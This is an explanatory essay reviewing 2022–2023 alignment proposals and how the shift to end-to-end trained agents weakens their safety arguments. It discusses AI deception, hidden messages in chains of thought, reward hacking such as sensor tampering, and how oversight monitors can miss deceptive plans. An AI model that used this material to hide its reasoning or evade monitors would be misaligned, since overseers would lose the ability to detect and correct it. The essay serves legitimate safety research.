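# Hedging alignment agendas against shifts in the dominant AI architecture

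## What changes when AI agents are trained rather than assembled

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment agenda is a set of research problems, with an argument for why solving them would make advanced AI safer. Some of these arguments hold only if developers build AI in a certain way. Several agendas from 2022 and 2023 relied on the expectation that capable systems would consist of many small requests to language models, joined by code and text that a person could read. Developers have since moved towards training models on whole tasks, from the first instruction to the final result. Hedging an agenda means organising its research so that much of the work stays useful if a different way of building AI becomes dominant.

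### Calls, scaffolds and rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. In a model call, a program sends the model a request, called the prompt, and gets back a response. A call carries nothing over from the previous one and cannot open a web page. An agent, which is a system that works through many steps towards a goal, therefore needs software around the model to assemble each prompt, carry out the actions requested in the response and store notes for later calls. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a whole run of an agent as a sequence of prompt and response pairs.

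That software is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) illustrates the term with an example from a coding agent's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before a run and "harness" for what operates during it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that this distinction does not hold in practice, because the software rebuilds the scaffold while running the harness.

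A scaffold can be as thin as a loop that sends a prompt, runs the requested action, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. In a composed system it is much thicker, because designers split the task into separate, bounded parts, and the system's ability comes largely from how those parts fit together. This approach is based on factored cognition, which means breaking a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought, a research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, explained the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a hard question and 100 assistants as able as you. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but they work so fast that you see their answers at once. Then each assistant gets 100 assistants too. In *Factored Cognition*, Ought asks which tasks would still be out of reach.

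Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a network to raise some score, and the result depends heavily on what that score measures. People or programs may judge the steps of the work, which is called process supervision, or only the final result, which is called outcome supervision. End-to-end training applies an outcome score to a whole system at once, without specifying what each part must do.

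For agents, the usual method of end-to-end training is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training program changes the weights so that whatever the model did in the better attempts becomes more likely. In the version behind DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model answers each question 16 times, and every attempt gets a number called its advantage:

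advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That advantage applies to every step in the attempt, so training reinforces a lucky guess in a correct solution as much as the sound steps around it, and discourages a good step in a failed attempt. DeepSeek's first training run rewarded only the final answer and putting the reasoning between set markers.

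*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of how this affects the steps. It compares models trained on grade-school problems with feedback on their reasoning steps (process-based) or only on their final answers (outcome-based). Both kinds of training produced about equally good final answers, but outcome-based training led to more errors in the reasoning behind them. In the best model trained directly on final answers, without first training on human solutions, 12.4% of correct answers had at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step and rises to 22.8% if only one did. Adding a learned reward model, itself trained only on whether final answers were right,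 also reduced the error rate to 5.5%. Outcome labels therefore don't always lead to bad reasoning, but a correct answer was fairly weak evidence of correct steps.

### One literature review, built twice

In April 2022 Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* worked through the case of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. Slightly condensed, the procedure runs:

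1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, which benefits the person hopes for, how they will decide.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Screen each study. Did it ask a closely related question about similar people? Is it a randomised trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? Is the risk of bias acceptable? Drop any study that fails a test.
4. Synthesise the remaining studies into an answer. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

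In a composed system, each step is one or more model calls, and ordinary code passes text between them. If the search returns 40 papers, the screening step could make 120 calls, each asking one yes-or-no question about one study, and a reviewer can check each answer against the paper. The designers can also train the parts separately. People read trial reports and record the risk of bias, and the screening model learns to match their judgements, regardless of whether anyone liked the system's final answer.

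A trained agent handles the question with a single model, which receives it along with a search tool and a browser and returns a report. During training, the model attempts many such tasks and receives a score for each result. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes one such product, an agent that learned through end-to-end reinforcement learning to plan a search, react to what it finds and backtrack. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), another model graded the responses during training, using known answers where these existed and written rubrics for more open-ended tasks. This kind of training does not prescribe a screening step, but the model may well screen studies if doing so tended to raise its scores.

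| Step | Composed system: what a reviewer can open | Composed system: what training rewards | Trained agent: what a reviewer can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | The restated question, as a separate output | Restatements that people judge faithful | A restatement, if the model wrote one |
| Search | The queries and the list of papers | Queries that people judge well chosen | The log of queries and of pages opened |
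| Screen | A yes or no for each study on each test | Agreement with human judgements on that test | Reasons for dropping a study, where the model wrote them down |
| Synthesise | The summary, beside the exact studies that went into it | Summaries faithful to those studies | The report and its citations |

In the trained agent, the reward for every row of the table is the score of the finished report. Two runs on the iron question might produce equally well-graded reports and so earn the same reward, even if the agent carefully checked every trial for bias in one run and only skimmed five abstracts in the other. If the grader also prefers a confident tone, training will favour whatever selection of studies allows that tone.

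A reviewer can check searches about equally well in either design, since a scaffold can log every query. With a trained agent, the reviewer loses the most information at screening. The agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, may contain reasons for dropping a study, but training on an outcome score does not require the agent to give its reasons or to give the real ones. Users of OpenAI's product see only the citations, a sidebar listing steps and sources, and a summary of the chain of thought written by a second model.

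The same pressure can arise in a system that was originally assembled from separate parts. If developers train all the parts of the four-step review together to improve users' ratings of its answers, Ought says this "messes with the meaning of the components". The part labelled "risk of bias" still returns a yes or no, but a yes may come closer to meaning that the study leads to a well-rated summary. Ought's example is MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi with three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Training adjusts all three together for reward, so that network need not describe the game in a way a person could interpret.

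The composed review can still be wrong. Ought called its own procedure far from great, and each call still goes to a neural network whose internal workings the reviewer cannot read. The advantage is only that the reviewer can see which step went wrong. Many systems also fall between assembled and trained. One, according to Ought, is WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system that kept separate steps but learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

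### Three changes that go by one name

In machine learning, "architecture" often means the layout of a neural network. The dispute over these agendas requires a broader definition that also includes how developers assemble and train a system. Architecture in this sense can change in three separate ways, and a safety argument can hold after one change but fail after another.

A new network design changes the layers and connections inside the model. If a model carried its reasoning from step to step as hidden numbers instead of text, an argument that relied on readable intermediate text would fail, even with the same training and scaffold.

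A new training method can change what a model does without changing its architecture. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an existing model, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model still wrote out its reasoning as text, but DeepSeek found the text hard to read, with English and Chinese occasionally mixed in one response, and added further training to make it clearer. Even when the text is readable, it is unclear whether each step contributes to the answer in the way it appears to, because the reward in that run did not depend on whether it did.

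Changing the scaffold that joins an agent's components leaves the network and its weights unchanged. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of app-programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. That is about one success against six on 50 tasks, and the comparison did not control for computing effort, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. They also cite GPT-4's rise from 2.7% to 28.3% on a set of software repairs when an optimised scaffold replaced an early one, which is harder to attribute to chance. When a new scaffold undermines a safety argument, it often does so by changing what information each call to the model receives. For example, an argument may require that each call receive only its own small subtask, and a scaffold that gives every call the full project history removes that condition without any retraining.

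The shift that disrupted the alignment agendas of 2022 and 2023 is mainly a change in training method, so a reviewer who looks only for a new kind of network could miss it.

### Trained agents still run inside scaffolds

Assembled systems have not disappeared. He and colleagues note that modern agents run inside scaffolds, and they describe a training method, now supported by several software frameworks, in which the model learns inside the same scaffold it will use after release. The scaffold controls the loop, and the training program has access only to the model calls. A scaffold may delegate work to subagents or replace a long history with a summary, and either can split one attempt into several training samples. In the team's runs with a coding agent, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4. Some of this splitting occurred because the same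 text can break into different tokens when the software reads it back in.

The reward is still usually an outcome score, and every sample from an attempt receives that score. A subagent that did its share badly gets credit if the whole attempt succeeded. A diagram of such an agent can look much like that of the composed literature review, with named parts passing text to each other, even though each part is under the same kind of training pressure as in the end-to-end design. Treating the agent as composed because of its diagram is probably the easiest mistake to make when checking a safety argument.

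The gains from this training vary widely. Training by He and colleagues raised a small open model's score from 41.8% to 56.4% on a standard set of software repairs. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on attempts from four scaffolds. Its score rose by less than one percentage point on average, while the best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.13 points. The result is a poor guide to the strongest agents, because the model learned from a fixed stock of recorded attempts and solved fewer than one task in ten on average even in its best scaffold. But it does show that a model can still depend heavily on the software around it after this kind of training.

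Other developers are blurring the line between assembled and trained agents by using scaffolds in training. *Co-Harness* (2026) alternates between revising the scaffold in response to failures and training the model on the attempts that the revised scaffold produces. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) uses a scaffold to generate lessons for a model that later runs without it. The move from assembled to trained is therefore a matter of degree, and two agents that both count as "trained" can differ in how much human-designed structure remains after training.

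### What it means to bet on an architecture

An agenda is a bet on an architecture when its safety argument includes a step that is true only of systems built that way. The bet succeeds only if the argument is right about those systems and people use them for important work. If people use other systems for that work, the argument can still be correct, but it no longer applies to much.

In a 2018 talk, Ought contrasted its programme with what it called the dominant approach to general AI, training agents in simulated environments. Four years later it wrote that it was "up in the air" which tasks would go to process-based systems, and conceded that end-to-end training had already won in computer vision and language processing. It concluded that work on process-based systems was urgent, because the better these systems were, the less pressure there would be to give up their structure. Ought's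 bet on process-based systems was thus partly an attempt to make them more likely to succeed, and it seems unfair to judge it only as a forecast.

To protect an agenda in case its favoured architecture loses out, researchers first need to establish what the proposals of 2022 and 2023 claimed and find the step in each argument that depends on the architecture. They then need to assess whether that architecture can stay competitive, by measuring how much of agents' ability comes from their scaffolds and watching for early signs that it can't. After that, they can restate safety claims for whole systems, test whether findings carry over to new systems, ask whether law could keep AI tool-like, and divide research effort between architectures.

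## What the proposals of 2022 and 2023 claimed

Between April 2022 and December 2023, researchers put forward seven proposals that tied the safety of advanced AI to structure that people could read. The researchers all distrusted large systems trained in one piece, but they differed on whether safety would come from how developers train the parts, how the parts fit together, how much of the computation people understand, or what the model writes down. The difference matters for hedging because end-to-end training destroys some of these features and barely affects others. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also argued in 2023 that agents built around language models could be safer, an argument the next section discusses.

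### Parts with separate jobs

Ought wanted to use factored cognition, the splitting of hard tasks into small ones, for work whose results come late or can't be measured. For example, nobody can train a model today on a vaccine's effects thirty years from now, but people can show a model how to do one step of the forecast and grade its attempts at that step. The designer could split up the tasks, but Ought thought the approach would scale better if the system did, because splitting a task is itself a short task.

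One of its examples was a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hires, so training favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a supervisor judges good in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Developers could also mix the two by training the adviser to imitate the supervisor and then using predicted long-term returns to pick among options that look about equally good beforehand.

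Ought's safety argument starts from the problem that nobody can write down a rule such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on an outcome score that doesn't fully separate good results from those that only look good. If a very capable system can raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting the institution that does the scoring, training will eventually favour that. Ought wanted to replace such scores by having people approve each component for doing its own job, on grounds they can check, so that no component gains by gaming the final measure. Ought called this approach "safety by construction". It also expected small components with little hidden memory to be less able to conceal extensive knowledge from their users.

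Ought conceded that training already shapes every layer of a neural network by what helps the network as a whole, so its proposal can only govern the level above the individual network. It also granted that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system on any single metric. To explain why developers might leave the structure alone anyway, Ought imagined a system in which one part suggests changes and another rejects any change that would blur the components' roles. Ought acknowledged that this defence was fairly narrow, because it works only within a single system and requires a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

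Commenters on Ought's post challenged that defence. One asked why the people running a system would adopt such a rule when they are under pressure to train for the final result. A reply suggested that they have their own reason for caution, because a system optimised on one set of tasks, without any insight into how it gets its results, may misbehave on unfamiliar ones. That is a real motive, but it seems too weak to support the rule Ought needed, since a developer could respond to the same worry by training on more varied tasks. Another commenter doubted that structure makes a complex system easier to predict. An engineer might learn more about a system's likely failures from knowing which outcome it was optimised for, and in what environment, than from reading thousands of lines of hand-written logic. The four-step literature review is small enough that this objection doesn't apply, but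 it might apply to a composed system with thousands of prompts.

Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), also divided the work, but for a different reason. His target was the picture of advanced AI as one agent that plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. He proposed to organise AI systems more like an institution. For a project such as building a factory, the work would go roughly as follows:

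1. People supply a goal as a prompt, perhaps with a budget and a sketch of the kind of plan they want.
2. Generative models produce many different plans, most of which nobody uses.
3. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and help people choose.
4. Separate agents carry out bounded pieces of the chosen plan, with schedules and spending limits.
5. Independent monitors track the results, and people revise the plan.

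Safety is supposed to come from the relationships between these roles. The planner has to output its plan in a form that other components can act on, so reviewers can inspect it. The agent that carries out a step did not choose the plan and has a limited budget. Because each component's mistakes have limited consequences, Drexler thought alignment methods that usually work could be good enough.

Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one very large model could write the plans, criticise them and audit the results under different prompts. Ought had already placed his earlier work on AI services between process-based and outcome-based systems, because the services have clear roles on a large scale but developers train each one on outcomes. An agent trained end to end could therefore fill a role in an open agency, as long as nobody trained the whole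 agency that way.

In March 2023 Drexler worked out the idea for language models under the name "role architectures". Each task is a separate episode, in which a model with fixed weights receives stated inputs, has a limited set of actions and carries nothing over. A new role often needs only a new prompt. Long-term memory breaks the separation between episodes, so he wanted stored information to be readable enough to audit, and admitted that this might make the system less capable. In a discussion of whether models would start to hide messages in ordinary language, he was willing to let planning models exchange information that people can't read, as long as the proposals they produce are clear. Ought would have had trouble accepting that, because its safety argument also depends on people being able to follow the steps within the planning.

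Drexler conceded that single agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving. He also conceded that other people could still build dangerous agents, and that stopping them might take human coordination that is hard to achieve.

His critics raised several problems:

- Well-behaved parts can make up a badly behaved whole. Corporations staffed by decent people sometimes pursue harmful goals and resist changing them, and components of an open agency could come under pressure to win larger budgets.
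- The comparison with single agents seemed unfair. Developers can also give a single agent a spending limit and require it to write out its plan. In either design, a written plan does not prove that the model behind it is honest.
- Human review might make an open agency too slow to stop a hostile AI. A defender replied that other models could do the evaluating, so that the system ran in real time at perhaps 10 to 20 times the hardware cost. The critic withdrew the point, having assumed that people took part in every decision. But the reply gains speed by removing people from the choice of plan, which Drexler had described as a human function.
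- Choosing among plans gives the people in charge little control over their content. A plan for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information. Even if people could compare four billion plans and choose one, their choice would convey log₂(4 × 10⁹) ≈ 32 bits, or 4 bytes.

The critic who made this last calculation suggested repeatedly giving feedback on pairs of plans, which would convey about two billion bits over the same number of plans. This would greatly increase control, but it could bring back the problem that open agencies are meant to avoid. If developers base this feedback on how well the finished projects turn out and use it to change the planner's weights, they are training the planner on outcomes.

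### Limiting the computation nobody understands

In February 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, announced Cognitive Emulation as its main safety proposal. Drexler would confine a powerful model to a role, but Conjecture did not want to build such a model at all. It called computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and said this covers most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", with as little Magic as possible.

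A component would reproduce the logic of some piece of human reasoning, whether it was implemented with a neural network or ordinary code. Its outputs and effects would have to match what a human mind would logically do, with nothing unaccounted for in the background. Engineers would mark any Magic they could not avoid. Conjecture compared this to the Rust programming language, which guarantees memory safety except in sections that the programmer has labelled "unsafe".

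Conjecture reasoned that people who understand a system's components can predict what the whole system will be able to do and keep it within the human range. Laws and institutions are already designed for actors with roughly human abilities, so they would continue to work. As a test, Conjecture proposed replacing the people in any scheme with cognitive emulations and seeing whether the scheme still behaves in much the same way. The emulations would be bounded tools that careful users could apply to harder problems, including the alignment of more powerful systems. Conjecture did not claim that they would be safe to leave unsupervised.

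The shift to trained agents therefore hurts Conjecture's proposal much more than Drexler's. Drexler's proposal can use a large model trained by reinforcement learning as a component. Conjecture wanted to avoid such models, and specifically ruled out "multimodal RL GPT5" in its announcement.

Conjecture conceded that its route to general AI was slower, that useful systems would need some Magic, and that malicious or careless users could still cause disaster. It explained the loss of speed by comparing Deep Blue, a chess machine that required a lot of bespoke human work, with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and is far stronger and in some sense simpler. Conjecture's approach resembles Deep Blue, so the comparison is also a fair summary of the case against the proposal.

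Conjecture withheld most of the technical detail because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, which limits any judgment of its method. Its announcement defines cognitive emulations as understandable enough to bound, but this sets a standard for success without showing that anyone can meet it. Weak performance by another hand-structured system doesn't refute the method either, since outsiders haven't seen it.

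One commenter disputed the claim that people have a lot of experience in building beneficial and safe systems out of human-level parts. The commenter argued that companies race each other to release AI, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety have raced for capabilities and handed them to others with few controls. Conjecture's reason for secrecy is an example of the problem. The criticism seems right about the broad claim, but it is weaker against a narrower one in Conjecture's footnotes, that people are at least familiar with how human thinking goes wrong and with the limits of the harm. That familiarity might not extend to a human-level system running as thousands of fast copies.

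Another objection is that others would copy a new design without its safety properties. If cognitive emulation proved to be a good way to make systems more capable, a competitor could take the components, stop tracking the Magic and remove the bounds. The research would then have opened another route to dangerous AI. Secrecy would help only until a product or a former employee revealed how the system works. A footnote in the announcement strengthens the objection. The main text says that these designs would limit how capable a system becomes, but the footnote corrects this to say that they would let the user limit it, which a user in a hurry might choose not to do.

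### Reasoning written where people can read it

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed using a model's written reasoning to oversee it. Researchers had recently found that models solve harder problems when they write out their steps, and Lanham saw this as a chance to approve or reject the reasoning before the model acts on it. She expected this to give stronger guarantees than checking answers alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* later found that monitors that see only actions and outputs do far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

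The plan depends on the reasoning being what Lanham called "authentic". It must include all the important steps, mean what a human reader would take it to mean, and cause the answer. Researchers would first need tests for this, such as corrupting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Then they would need models that pass the tests. One of Lanham's ideas was to use networks with fewer layers, which can do less work in a single pass and so depend more on what they write. Another was to train a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state halfway through its reasoning. Researchers would then train the model to make that guess fail, because the rest of the text probably matters if the internal state doesn't yet contain the answer.

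The last step is oversight, in which automated tools would scan the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking and stop the action if they found any. Developers could also train the model to reason in ways that people approve of, but Lanham warned that this might teach it to disguise its reasoning or hide messages in the text (steganography). She described her existing tests as qualitative and far from foolproof, and accepted that researchers might never meet some of the conditions.

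Someone from Ought commented that it was making a similar bet, with one major difference. Ought avoided end-to-end optimisation of the reasoning, while Lanham's proposal left that open. Ought also wanted to split the reasoning into steps that do not share the wider context, so that no step would have enough information to solve the whole problem internally. Ought hoped this design would force the written output of each step to carry the information, a property that Lanham had to test for.

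The other comments raised doubts about that property. One objection was that many decisions are easier to make than to justify, so forcing a model to explain everything would reduce its performance outside fields such as mathematics and programming. Another was that training on the correctness of conclusions would encourage the model to pack more meaning into each word than a human reader would find there, and that penalising departures from normal human language might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. One commenter pointed out that people often rationalise decisions they have already made for other reasons, and asked what would stop a model from doing the same. Lanham replied that good tests should detect reasoning that does not cause the answer, and that breaking the reasoning into separate calls might make long rationalisations less likely.

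A deeper objection was that the most dangerous plan might involve no suspicious reasoning. An AI that designs a fusion generator could harm people as a side effect without reasoning about them, and an overseer reading its text would have to work out the consequences on its own. Lanham accepted that her proposal would not cover this. She was trying to remove one especially bad kind of failure, in which a model reasons its way to deceiving people or seeking power.

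Fabien Roger, in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (March 2023), approached written reasoning as a forecaster. Instead of describing a safe system, he described a world that he thought fairly likely and asked what safety research would be useful in it. He put about 20% on the following three hypotheses all being true if general AI arrives before 2030:

- The first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core.
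- A language model will not be able to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single pass through its network.
- Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, for instance as notes to themselves or prompts to each other.

The second hypothesis rests on a count of serial steps, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. In one pass, a network of the usual kind performs about as many serial steps as it has layers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes and reads back allows another pass:

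available serial steps ≈ layers × tokens written

Even if only one token in ten carries useful information, writing 4,000 tokens multiplies the available steps by about 400. Roger expected models before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers, and judged that working out a plan to defeat humanity would take more steps than that. He compared this with a person, who needs minutes to find a complex deceptive plan. Since a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, that is more than 100,000 steps in a row. If the comparison holds, a model would have to write down part of such a plan.

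Roger did not think this was enough to make the systems safe. Training on human feedback could reward a model for hiding information in its text, because doing so lets it reason more in the same number of words, and users who want accurate answers may not object. He suggested altering the text between calls to disrupt hidden messages, or using training methods too weak to teach the model a code, such as reinforcement learning with few steps or on a small part of the network.

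He also wanted a monitor that almost never misses a deceptive plan. In his example, a system runs for ten years and at first produces one such plan an hour. If that rate stays constant, the probability that at least one plan gets past the monitor is 0.08, which implies that the monitor misses about one in a million. If each plan provides feedback that makes the average gap between plans 1% longer, the probability falls to 0.0006. This improvement depends on feedback making deceptive plans rarer and not just harder to spot, and Lanham had already warned that feedback might make them harder to spot.

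Roger's conditions are less demanding than Lanham's. He thought that complete reasoning was poorly defined and often expensive, and that human writing is so full of false justifications that models would learn to produce them too. His argument allows a model to skip steps or make up reasons on ordinary tasks, as long as the most dangerous tasks are too hard to do without writing down some of the real steps. Unlike Ought, he also included groups of language models that developers train together by reinforcement learning, and his argument still holds for them if their text remains readable.

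He acknowledged several ways it might fail. Reinforcement learning with enough computing power might produce a private language much more efficient than English, or remove the need for text altogether. New designs might allow far more steps in a single pass. An AI with extraordinary skill at hacking or manipulation might not need to plan at length. Roger later defined text-based reasoning more precisely, and *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts that definition. The system must use at least a million serial operations to produce an answer, and information must pass through a form people can understand at least once every 100,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications. The text does not have to be faithful. The definition allows much more hidden computation than the 2,000 layers of the original argument, so a system could meet it and still have room to plan out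 of sight.

Roger also used the hypotheses to criticise Drexler's open agency model. On a strict reading of the model, feedback from the world improves only the simple agents that carry out plans, and the planner is too weak to write code or manipulate people. Roger doubted that such a system could compete, because the best planners are the most capable language models, and their skill at planning comes with those other abilities. On a loose reading, feedback also reaches the planner, and the only rule is that the parts communicate in English. Roger's hypotheses already cover such a system, which has the same safety problems. He put the probability that the first general AI systems would be strict open agencies at 5%. A commenter replied that at least 90% of AI systems competitive with human professionals would be open agencies that keep no memory between tasks, because nothing else would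 be reliable enough to sell. The move towards trained agents favours Roger's view.

### Agency in the scaffold

The remaining two proposals took it as given that developers would build agents and addressed where the agency should come from. In 2023 Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, wrote about programs such as AutoGPT, an early agent scaffold, which he called language model cognitive architectures. In his account, a language model is like a person with excellent automatic command of language but no lasting goals, no memory of events and no ability to stop and reconsider. A script can supply what is missing by storing the user's goal as text, prompting the model to break it into subgoals, calling the model again to choose and check each action, and retrieving notes from similar situations in the past.

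Herd's approach to safety relied on the agent's goals and much of its planning being in ordinary language. Users could include reducing harm and accepting correction among the top-level goals, and the script would repeat these in the prompt often enough to keep guiding the agent. The script could also prompt the agent to compare its plans with the goals and call for a human when a plan might violate them, change them or remove the agent from human control. Herd thought it would be a mistake to leave that judgement entirely to the agent. A commenter added that the structure around the model was then hand-written and easy to edit, so some alignment work might come to resemble writing a constitution.

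Herd listed many weaknesses in his proposal. The text might not reflect the computation that produced it, and logs would soon be too long for people to read without help. The agent's interpretation of its goals might drift as it learned. The cost of calling large models might push developers towards agents that do their core processing in something other than language. He noticed that an instruction to preserve the agent's goals could conflict with an instruction to accept correction, because a person who inspects the agent's thoughts might decide to change its goals. He also expected powerful open-source agents to make misuse much worse, so the copying objection to Conjecture also applies to his proposal.

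In December 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt explicitly compared two ways to get more powerful behaviour from a language model. Developers can build a scaffold around the model, or they can finetune it, which means training it further so that its weights change and it performs better on a task. He considered agents whose agency comes from scaffolding much better for safety, because developers can make them highly transparent by construction.

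His reason was that the effect of finetuning depends on how much is done. A little finetuning mostly steers the model's choice among things a person might say. After a lot of it, the model can use its knowledge in ways that no longer resemble human writing and that nobody can follow. He still saw a use for finetuning in instilling virtues such as honesty, and expected nearly all good systems to combine it with scaffolding. He compared finetuning to on-the-job training and the scaffold to the management structure. He acknowledged that the record of general learning methods beating hand-designed structure was a problem for this strategy, though not necessarily a fatal one. There is also no sharp line between the two approaches, since trained agents can have elaborate scaffolds too.

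### What end-to-end training does to each proposal

Some of the effects in the table are ones that the proposals' authors predicted, while others follow from how end-to-end training works.

| Proposal | Feature the safety rests on | What end-to-end training does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ought: process-based systems | People judge each component by how well it does its own job | Replaces that standard with a shared score, so a component's label may stop describing what it does |
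| Lanham: externalised reasoning oversight | The written reasoning is readable, complete and causes the answer | Rewards the answer whether or not the reasoning has these properties |
| Drexler: open agency and role architectures | Separate roles, inspectable plans and bounded tasks | Does little harm if developers train each role separately; a shared score can reward planners and critics for working together against the reviewer |
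| Conjecture: Cognitive Emulation | People understand most of the computation and can bound what the system can do | Removes the feature, because new abilities come from changes to the weights that nobody understands |
| Roger: translucent thoughts | Dangerous plans take too many steps to avoid passing through text | Leaves the need for text in place at first, but may turn the text into a private code |
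| Herd: language model cognitive architectures | Goals and plans in ordinary language steer the agent | Can leave the same text in the logs while learned tendencies do more of the steering |
| Cotton-Barratt: agency through scaffolding | The agent's pursuit of goals comes from code and prompts that people wrote | Moves more of it into the weights |

Ought had presented its case for process supervision as the worldview behind Elicit, and in September 2022 it was still planning a "lab meeting" on factored cognition. By March 2023, according to Roger, Ought had shifted its focus to another project, and he knew of nobody else working on factored cognition. Conjecture announced its programme without a timetable or technical milestones, so outsiders have had little to measure it against. Lanham's work has a clearer sequel, a follow-up she published in July 2023 on measuring and improving the faithfulness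 of model-generated reasoning, meaning how far the text reflects what produced the answer. According to Forethought's staff profile, *Tamera Lanham*, she worked on this subject in Anthropic's alignment team before becoming a visiting scholar at Forethought. Researchers can test faithfulness in any model that writes out its reasoning, including a trained agent, so this part of her agenda did not depend on composed systems becoming dominant.

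## Finding the architectural premise in a safety argument

To find out how much a safety argument depends on one architecture, a reviewer can write out its steps and check each one against another kind of system:

1. Write the argument as numbered premises that lead to its conclusion. Include assumptions that the author put into a definition or thought too obvious to defend.
2. Sort the premises into four kinds. *Structure* covers how the parts fit together and what each may do. *Information* covers what each part, or a person watching, can see. *Training pressure* covers what training rewards, and so which habits the system probably has. *Economics* covers who will build and use such systems, and why.
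3. Replace the composed system with a trained agent of equal ability, and keep the task, tools and users the same. This is the substitution test.
4. Mark each premise as failing, weakening or standing. For those that stand, check that they still support the step the author used them for.

The premises that fail or weaken when the architecture is replaced are the architectural ones. The replacement has to be equally capable. If it were more capable and the argument broke down, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the cause was the new architecture or the general difficulty of controlling stronger systems.

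Sorting the premises helps because each kind needs different evidence. Someone with access to the scaffold can check premises about structure by reading its code, and premises about information by looking at what goes into each model call. Premises about training pressure are harder to check because they depend on rewards that outsiders often can't see. Economic premises are forecasts of what people will do, so inspecting the system can't settle them.

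### The case for language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) is a good paper to practise on because they state most of their premises openly and attach numbers to the conclusion. They define a language agent as a large language model joined to files of sentences that play the roles of the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. A program determines how the model uses those sentences to choose actions.

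The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident starts with a written backstory. The program records what the resident observes, asks the model which memories matter, and has it write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, begins a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

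The paper claims that this design eases three problems.

One is reward misspecification, where the score used in training doesn't match what the designers want. Researchers once tried to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent's user would write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense would rule out flipping.

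Another is goal misgeneralisation, where a system does well in training by pursuing a different goal from the intended one. An agent that learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when there were more keys than chests. A user can tell a language agent that keys are only useful for opening chests.

The last problem is uninterpretability. Nobody can read a goal off a network's weights, but a language agent keeps its goals and plans in files that anyone can open and read. The paper accepts that the model inside the agent remains opaque, and compares it to a person's neurons, which are also hard to interpret even though we can usually explain what people do by citing their reasons.

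They also consider whether an advanced model might develop its own goals and slip them into the plans it writes. They think this would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to go into the agent's memory, where people could find it. As further protection, a second model could grade every plan for danger, or the program could be designed to act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

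### The same argument with a trained agent

The table lists the argument's premises and what happens to each if the kind of trained agent that developers build in 2026 replaces the language agent.

| Premise | Kind | After the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| A program written by people decides when the model plans and acts | Structure | Weakens |
| The user states the goal in ordinary language | Information | Stands |
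| No reward function shapes how the agent pursues that goal | Training pressure | Fails |
| Beliefs and plans are in readable text, and that text drives the actions | Information | Weakens |
| The model's weights do not change while the agent runs | Training pressure | Usually stands, but supports less |
| Nobody tells the model that it drives an agent | Information | Fails |
| Developers and customers will prefer language agents | Economics | Weakens |

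In the paper, the natural-language goal and the absence of a reward function are almost the same point, because a goal written as a sentence is not a mathematical function. This doesn't hold for trained agents. Users can instruct them in English without writing a reward function, but that doesn't remove the reward functions already used over many rounds of training. If training rewarded raising the underside of a brick, the agent may understand the sentence about Legos and still tend to flip bricks.

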